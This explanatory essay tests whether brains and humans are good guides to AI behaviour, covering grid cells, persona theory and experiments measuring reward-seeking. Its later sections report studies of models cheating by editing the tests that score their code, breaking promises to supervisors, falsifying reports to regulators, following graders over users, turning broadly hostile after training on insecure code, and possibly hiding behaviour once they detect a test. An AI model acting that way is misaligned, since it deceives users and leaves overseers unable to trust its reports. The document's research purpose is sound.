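Some claims of convergence concern individual units rather than overall scores. Grid cells, discovered in rats in 2005, fire whenever the animal reaches any of the points that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. They help with path integration, or tracking one's position from one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. The cells come in groups called modules, each with its own spacing between points.

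In 2018 two teams, one of them at DeepMind, reported that networks trained on path integration had developed units similar to grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, later reported hexagonal grid cells in networks whose units could not have negative activity. If the task alone produced such a distinctive pattern, it would be a remarkable case of convergence between trained networks and the brain.

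In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings to track their position. Most learned to do so to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network counted as having them if just one unit scored above a threshold.

Whether grids appeared depended on what the researchers trained the networks to output. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did networks trained to output simulated place cells whose activity faded with distance. Grids appeared when each simulated place cell had a particular ring of inhibition around its centre, which favours patterns that repeat at a certain distance. The width the researchers chose for the place cells set the spacing of the grid. When they gave the place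 cells varied sizes and several firing locations each, as real ones have, the networks navigated just as well but did not develop grids.

Researchers had adjusted the setup until the match appeared, so they were almost certain to find one. Schaeffer and his co-authors think it highly unlikely that such networks would have predicted grid cells if nobody had already known about them.

Sorscher and others replied that their theory already explained when grids should appear, and released a network that formed grids with simpler place cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, found that these grids were square and disappeared when the network's dropout rate was lowered from 0.5 or set to zero. The network still tracked its position well without the grids.

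Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, accept parts of both positions. They don't think sensitivity to settings is a decisive objection, since the brain could use the right settings, but they note that real place cells don't appear to have the required ring of inhibition. They also conclude that networks reliably learn grid cells if they have to track position, encode it precisely and keep their activity low and non-negative, although nobody has identified the exact constraints. But a grid pattern alone doesn't show which task a network was trained on, because Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like units in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space.

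A network can also have grid cells without relying on them. In standard recurrent networks, units that fire in parallel bands perform path integration, and the network can keep track of its position without its grid cells. In mice, disrupting grid cells impairs path integration, so the similar-looking units have different functions in the network and the brain.

Brain scores did not reflect this difference. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and others reported that networks of this type predicted recordings from the relevant part of the mouse brain almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the networks scored well because their activity was varied enough to fit almost anything. They measured this variety with the effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of the activity in direction i. Four directions with equal variance give 4,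 while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06. When this number is high, a regression can use more directions of activity to make its predictions. Brain scores did rise with it in the mouse data, and other laboratories found the same relationship for macaque vision and human hearing.

Dimensionality can't be the whole explanation. Parra's untrained networks had 62 to 83 effective dimensions and the English-trained ones had at most about 26, yet the English-trained networks scored much higher on the passages.

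### Replay that nobody programmed

DeepMind's Atari agent replays experiences because its programmers built replay into it. *Brain-like Replay Naturally Emerges in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learned what to replay. The agent moves through a five-by-five grid, where it must visit a checkpoint for a small reward before it can collect a larger one at the goal. One recurrent network, modelled on the hippocampus, predicts locations and remembers rewards. Another, modelled on the prefrontal cortex, chooses actions. The two networks can exchange signals only when the agent has just received a reward and is standing still.

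During these pauses, the first network ran through sequences of neighbouring locations, much as place cells do in a resting rat. When the researchers moved the checkpoint, the agent replayed the new shortcut more and more often, as rats had done in a similar experiment. The agent adapted without any change to its weights.

The ablations indicate that the signals from the hippocampal network were useful. The agent collected less reward when the researchers replaced them with noise or zeros, and the more steps of replay they masked, the worse it did. Replacing the signals sent to the hippocampal network had no effect. Shuffling the order of the messages did little harm, although replay in rats is so recognisable because of its order.

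This experiment is better evidence of convergence than the early grid cell results, because nobody specified which locations the agent should replay. But the researchers built in two modules based on the brain, a network trained to report locations, and a channel that opens only at rest. The experiment supports the idea that replay is useful to a system with this structure, but it does not show that an ordinary agent would develop replay or that an engineer should prefer this arrangement to a replay buffer.

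### What a brain score can support about AI cognition

A high score that survives good controls is evidence that a network's activity contains information that also varies in the brain, but the two can share this information even if they don't share a mechanism. For example, a film's subtitle file would help predict activity in a viewer's language areas because it lists the words the viewer hears, but the file doesn't process language.

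To find out whether two systems share a mechanism, researchers have to change something in each and compare what happens. The Transmitter gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. Its side effects could help predict how much a patient improves, but treating one of them, such as a headache, would leave the improvement unchanged, because the headache does not cause it. The grid cell experiments included an intervention of this kind, and it revealed a difference that the brain score had not shown. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object to treating a correlation between the length of a model's written reasoning and people's reaction times as a sign of shared reasoning. Such a correlation could arise without shared reasoning, because harder problems may take almost any solver longer.

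Even when two systems share a mechanism, they may have different motives. TD-Gammon and a mouse may both learn from reward-prediction errors, but the formula for the error, δ, is the same whether the reward, r, stands for food, a won game or a user's approval. Finding such errors in an AI system would help explain how it learns, but researchers would still have to find out what it pursues.

Inferring that a network has experiences is a larger step still. A spreadsheet can compute δ, but few people would conclude that it feels disappointed when δ is negative. Someone who believes that a particular brain mechanism is enough for experience needs a theory of consciousness to support that belief, and evidence from interventions that the network has the mechanism.

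## Predicting AI behaviour and values from human beings

Brain analogies have been poor guides to which machine learning methods work. Inferring from this that human beings are poor guides to how AI will think and what it will want is itself an argument from analogy. The record on methods supports that conclusion only if whatever made those comparisons fail is also present when people forecast AI behaviour from human beings.

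People behave in so many ways that a forecaster can find a human precedent for almost any AI. She could cite loyal butlers to predict an obedient AI, or palace coups to predict a treacherous one. If she picks the precedent after making up her mind, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it is almost no evidence for her prediction. The same is true of a brain analogy chosen to fit a finished method.

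Copying a feature of the brain and predicting AI behaviour from human behaviour differ in other respects. An engineer who copies a feature adds one part to a system that lacks the rest and hopes to improve performance, whereas a forecaster wants to know how a whole system will behave, whether or not the behaviour is useful. The system may also have learned its behaviour from people. The text that people write affects what a language model writes, but a cat's visual cortex has no effect on how a network classifies photographs. The relevant record is therefore how well people have predicted AI behaviour from human behaviour, and the record of brain-inspired methods can't settle whether such predictions are reliable.

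### Three routes to resemblance

An AI system can come to resemble people by three routes, which support different predictions.

| Why the AI resembles people | What this helps to predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It works by a similar mechanism | How it learns and what mistakes it makes | What it pursues |
| Its training rewards similar things | Which strategies become more common | Whether it keeps them when the rewards stop |
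| It learned from human text | How it responds in situations people often write about | How it responds in new situations or after further training |

Suppose an AI assistant praises a user's hopeless business plan. If it learned flattery from text, a version that has only been through pretraining should already flatter. If the people who rated its answers preferred praise, flattery should increase as training on their ratings continues, and different raters could reduce it. Animals rewarded only some of the time keep trying for longer after the rewards end than animals rewarded every time, so an assistant that learns in a similar way might keep flattering for longer if its flattery was only sometimes rewarded. The claim that AI will flatter because people do is too general to favour any of these predictions.

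### A learner and its built-in teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, bases his predictions on similarity of mechanism. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain, includes the cortex and hippocampus and learns nearly all its content. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards. Squirrels and people have learning subsystems of broadly the same design, but their steering subsystems reward different things, such as burying nuts in squirrels and social standing in people.

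People feel ashamed when they blunder in front of a colleague they admire, yet no gene contains the concept of a colleague. Adam Marblestone, who has developed similar ideas since 2016, explains Byrnes's solution to this puzzle in the magazine Asterisk. In Byrnes's account, innate circuits make a baby laugh when it detects mild signs of danger, such as tickling, but is otherwise safe. A group of cells that he calls a Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict laughter. Inputs that improve the prediction keep their connections, while the other connections weaken. Years later, neurons that represent an awkward pause in a meeting may have become good predictors of laughter, and they can set off nervous laughter.

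Some findings fit this theory. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put detailed instructions. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the song it learned from a tutor, so a brain can calculate rewards from something it has learned. The same circuits suppress this error signal when the bird sings to a mate. Marblestone says the theory is "far from validated in its details", and these findings are evidence only about how brains work.

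The argument about AI needs four premises:

1. Powerful AI will combine a general learner with a separate source of rewards, as the brain does.
2. Human kindness depends on particular social instincts in the steering subsystem.
3. General intelligence does not require those instincts. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of them and are still highly capable.
4. Developers will choose the rewards, and nobody yet knows how to write rewards that produce kindness.

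If all four hold, an AI could have a very brain-like mechanism and still want things that no person wants for their own sake, such as a larger balance in a company's bank account. Likeness to the brain would then be a reason to expect alien motives. This fits the earlier point that a mouse and a backgammon program can share a learning rule while pursuing different rewards.

The first premise is the most doubtful. Byrnes thinks that language models will not lead to true general intelligence, and that researchers will converge on a design that learns continuously, as brains do. Marblestone concedes that if large enough language models can reach general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. That possibility has become harder to dismiss now that language models solve open problems in mathematics. For someone who gives the brain-like design a 30% chance,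 Byrnes's conclusion applies only to that 30% of cases. The second premise could be true of people but not of a language model, which might learn kind behaviour from text.

Marblestone draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same theory. He wants neuroscientists to compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts and work out how rewards produce concern for others. Hinton has become more optimistic because maternal instinct lets a baby control a far more capable mother, and Marblestone thinks this work could turn Hinton's suggestion into a research programme. But this proposal also depends on the first premise, and Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

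### Evolution as a warning

Byrnes compares AI with a brain. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared AI training with the process that produced the brain. His argument, from 2022, runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection judged our ancestors by a single criterion, how many copies of their genes they passed on.
2. It produced minds that could do far more than it had selected for, such as building rockets.
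3. Those minds did not adopt the criterion as their goal. People use contraception and buy sweeteners without calories.
4. AI training is a similar search, which keeps whatever internal machinery scores well.

Soares concludes that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than the aims its developers tried to instil. He expects this to happen abruptly, in what he calls a sharp left turn.

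Few people dispute the facts about contraception or rockets, so the argument depends mostly on the comparison between selection and training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls it a "bad analogy". In each generation, he points out, animals are born, learn and die, and what they learned is lost. Selection then slightly changes the balance of traits. At ten learning steps a second, a life of 25 years contains about eight billion learning steps for one step of selection. Once people could pass on much of their knowledge through culture, less of it was lost, and their abilities grew very quickly. AI training has no comparable loss, because each update changes the weights directly and the next update builds on it. Pope therefore thinks that training resembles learning within a lifetime. He also rejects a version of the analogy in which programmers play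 the part of evolution, because programmers choose designs for quite different reasons.

Critics replied that this account of culture is too simple, because other animals also pass on some of what they learn. They added that explaining a historical event does not stop it from being evidence. That is true, but the explanation shows where the evidence applies. If humans leapt ahead because culture preserved knowledge that would otherwise have been lost at death, their leap is weak evidence about a system that never loses what it has learned.

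Pope's reply is more convincing about the speed of progress than about aims. Even if training moves at a very different pace from evolution, human beings are still a case in which optimisation for one thing produced agents that pursue others. A single case shows that this can happen, but not how often. The brain, as the only working example of general intelligence, had the same limitation as evidence. Developers can also do something natural selection could not: test a half-trained system in situations where the intended aim and a substitute lead to different behaviour, and then change the training.

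### Values that form within a lifetime

If AI training resembles learning within a lifetime, the relevant evidence is how individual people come to value things. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and Pope argued in 2022 that the field was neglecting this evidence. The genome cannot specify which neurons will represent a friend, yet most people come to care about their friends, their children and even their dogs, and not only about the pleasant feelings they bring. Some learning process must therefore turn fairly simple rewards into concern for things in the world. Turner and Pope argued that understanding this process might allow researchers to use it in AI.

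Selection explains why a mechanism exists, but not how it works. Evolution selected for people caring about each other, and AI will not face the same selection, but that doesn't rule out the same mechanism working in AI. The aerodynamics of birds, for example, also apply to aeroplanes, which were not selected for flight as birds were and can lift a ton, which no bird can.

A harder objection is that people's concern for others varies widely, especially towards those with less power, such as farm animals. A powerful AI that treated people the way people treat chickens would be a disaster. The variation could still be informative if somebody found its causes, for instance by comparing people who grew up in similar conditions but came to value different things.

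Byrnes's theory is that concern for others depends on specific innate rewards. If so, copying the way people learn will not reproduce that concern without those rewards. High-functioning sociopaths are some evidence for Byrnes, since they learn about the world well without developing the usual compassion. Turner and Pope's argument requires the general learning process to account for more of that concern. Nobody has worked out the mechanism in enough detail to settle this, so human kindness is better evidence that a learner can come to care about others than that a particular AI will.

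Good conduct also depends on the social norms and institutions around a person. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems remain unconstrained by these. An accountant may be honest partly because she could lose her licence. An AI system with the same values but no licence to lose might behave differently.

### Human psychology applied to language models

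Several predictions from human psychology have proved correct in tests on language models. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and others tested seven principles of persuasion on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They asked it to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it should refuse to do. Across 28,000 conversations, it complied with 33% of plain requests and 72% of those that used a principle such as authority or commitment. Psychologists had described these principles decades earlier, so this was a real prediction. But the effect was much weaker in a pilot test on the larger GPT-4o, and a psychologist who knew only about people could not have predicted which model would be easier to persuade.

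The same year, Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and others tested GPT-4o for cognitive dissonance, the tendency of people to bring their attitudes into line with what they have done. After it wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, its ratings of him moved toward the essay's position. They moved further when the researchers had given it an apparent choice of essay, as happens with people. This is a surprisingly specific match, although it concerns what the model wrote and doesn't show that it felt discomfort.

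Other results match human psychology only in part. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that language models, like people, judged harm from doing nothing more leniently than harm from acting, but the models' bias was stronger. Unlike the human participants, the models also tended to answer "no" to moral questions however the researchers worded them, so a model could advise both against an action and against refraining from it. The researchers' comparisons suggested that these biases came from the training that turns a model into a chatbot, rather than from the human text it learned from earlier.

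Human psychology is a very poor guide to a model's behaviour when the outcome depends on how the network stores what it learns. In a 2025 experiment on what they called subliminal learning, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that might refer to owls and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different weights. No theory of human learning predicts that people will pick up a preference by reading numbers written by someone who has it.

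A model's descriptions of its own thinking can mislead for a similar reason. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that it ended in 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Human text contains many explanations of that method, so it was a good guide to how the model would explain its answer but a poor guide to how the model calculated it.

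These experiments suggest that human psychology is most useful for predicting AI behaviour where people have written a lot about how others respond, as they have about authority and persuasion. The experiments do not show how often such predictions succeed, because researchers choose effects that seem likely to transfer, and striking similarities or differences are easier to publish than dull results.

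### The character a model plays

According to the persona selection model, which Anthropic researchers published in early 2026, pretraining on human text teaches a network to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, to predict what a model will do, a forecaster should ask what kind of character would behave in the way its training rewarded. The account would explain some odd incidents, such as one in 2025 when a Claude model running a small shop in Anthropic's office told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

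In another 2026 study, Christina Lu and others, working with Anthropic, had three open models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity. The main direction of variation separated roles similar to the Assistant from the rest. A similar direction existed before assistant training, when it was associated with human roles such as consultants and therapists. During long emotional conversations, the models tended to drift away from the Assistant. Limiting that drift reduced harmful answers by roughly half. This is stronger evidence than a brain score because the researchers changed the activity and saw the behaviour change.

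Another experiment shows how a small amount of training can affect the whole character. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The character account explains both results, since a teacher's helper and a saboteur might write the same code but would behave differently in other situations.

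This explanation is much easier to give after seeing the results. Before publishing, the researchers showed colleagues a list of possible results, and the colleagues rated the real ones as highly surprising. A later test was closer to a prediction. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. If training selects a character, changing what the cheating implies about that character should have this effect.

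Good behaviour can also carry over to situations outside training. Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including some outside the areas used in training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This counts against a strict reading of Soares's argument, in which abilities carry over to new situations but aims do not.

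The character account is hard to test because fiction and history contain so many characters that a forecaster can find one to fit almost any behaviour. Its predictions can be proved wrong only if she names the character in advance. The account may also describe only part of the system, since long training for high scores could create habits that belong to no character in the training text. Such habits would be hard to notice on a benchmark, because a model that behaves well out of a habit of satisfying graders would also score well.

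### Testing whether training makes models seek reward

Researchers had argued for years about whether reinforcement learning creates systems that pursue reward, and there were examples for both sides among humans and other animals. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever hundreds of times an hour for electrical stimulation of certain brain areas. Students, similarly, learn to please an examiner. Ajeya Cotra compared AI developers to a child who has inherited a company and must choose an adult to run it from a group of candidates, some of whom only want to look good to the child. Turner, on the other side, pointed out that someone who has never taken a drug doesn't crave it, however rewarding it would be. In his view, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and a learner need not think about reward.

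In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure reward-seeking, the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the process that scores its outputs, rewards. A belief here is information that training has stored in the model and that affects what it does. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so the researchers needed a way to tell them apart. Telling a model about the grader in its instructions is unreliable because some models recognise the test. One model, for example, reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

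The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training:

1. Another language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, set in a world where the grader rewards one behaviour. It writes a matching set in which some other authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. One copy of the tested model trains on both sets. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
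3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each shows the behaviour.

The grader gap is the rate of the behaviour in the copy whose grader rewards it minus the rate in the copy whose grader rewards the opposite. The test needs an opposing authority because a helpful model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style might infer that users like it too.

The researchers applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

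| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers used log-odds for most of their results, because a rate already near 0 or 100% cannot move much further. On that scale the late gap is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91), or about 4.2, and the early gap is about 0.7. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents. So learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep promises, but the documents did not teach it to break them. The results were similar on a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

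The growth extended beyond honesty to neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, which the researchers measured on 14 sets of tasks. Over the run, the versions increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to any authority.

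The researchers also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. The measurement mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests that scored their code. On one choice of style, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version, but only from 2 to 15 for another model, Kimi K2.5.

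A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, includes a case without implanted beliefs. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it. The test may also have missed it, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times and warn that a poor set-up could cause a negative result on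 a new model.

The definition also doesn't specify why a model seeks reward. A student may care about marks for their own sake or because she wants a place at medical school. Similarly, a reward-seeking model may pursue the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. The experiment does not distinguish between these motives, although models with different motives might behave very differently when nobody is grading them.

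### Why a trait spreads during training

To predict which models will seek reward, researchers need to know what makes such a trait more common. An equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, gives a precise way to ask. Suppose s is 1 for outputs that show a trait and 0 for the others, and w is the factor by which a training update multiplies each output's probability. The average of w must be 1, since the probabilities still add up to one. The change in the trait's frequency is then

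ΔT = E[ws] − E[s] = Cov(w, s)

where E is the average over the model's outputs before the update and Cov is the covariance. If a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts and the update makes those attempts 1.5 times as likely, the frequency rises by 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.05, to 15%. The developer need not have rewarded that reasoning. It only has to occur more often in attempts that score well.

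*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests how well this works in practice. Its first experiment used a small artificial system that rewarded actions for their quality. Some actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but was not itself rewarded. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation tracked these changes very well. The paper then applies the same approach to small language models.

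Unlike Soares's use of evolution, this one needs only the algebra, which holds for any population whose members become more or less common, whether they are finches or sentences. In Norton's terms, the algebra is the fact that covers both cases. Pope's objections do not apply to it, because it does not depend on assumptions about lifetimes or culture. But we can use it to make predictions only after someone has measured which traits go along with reward.

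Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups. They want such measurements to give researchers a shared way to compare and test the qualitative arguments that dominate the debate.

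*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training should favour reward-seeking, and proposes that more varied training makes it more likely. A simpler example shows why. Suppose a habit that works in only one training environment occurs in 1 of every 100 attempts there, while reasoning about the grader occurs in 1 of every 10,000 attempts but works everywhere. If each success strengthens a strategy equally, reasoning about the grader receives more total reinforcement than the habit once there are more than 100 environments. If it starts out ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many environments. In the paper's model, the boundary between the two outcomes is also roughly a straight line when initial rarity and the number of environments are plotted on logarithmic scales.

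The comparison with students suggests something similar. A pupil with one teacher can learn that teacher's favourite topics, but a pupil with fifty does better to learn what examiners want. The mathematical model also relates the variety needed to how rare the strategy was at the start. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same amount of computation for each. If reward-seeking did not increase with variety, they would have to give up the explanation, even though it seems natural for pupils.

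### Correcting an analogy with a measurement

The numbers in this example are invented. One forecaster, reasoning from rats and examinees, gives a 60% chance that a certain training run makes a model more reward-seeking. Another, reasoning from people who have never tried a drug, gives 20%. A test for this effect is eight times as likely to give a clear positive result if the run had the effect as if it did not. Because the test can miss a real effect, a negative result is only three times as likely if the run did not have the effect as if it did.

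| | Starts from 60% | Starts from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 92% | 67% |
| After a negative result | 33% | 8% |

Both forecasters should now think reward-seeking more likely than not in a model that tested positive, and unlikely in one that tested negative. Their human examples gave them no reason to treat the two models differently, because both models learned from rewards. The simple claim that learners come to want their rewards fits badly with the measurements of Olmo and the early version of o3. The claim that learners pay more attention to the grader after enough varied training fits better, but its details come from experiments on models rather than from the human examples.

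A measurement outweighs an analogy only for systems similar to those tested. The o3 results are weak evidence about a model that works alone for weeks, or one that has had extensive safety training. Højmark and colleagues are also unsure whether their method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone had implanted its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise behave.
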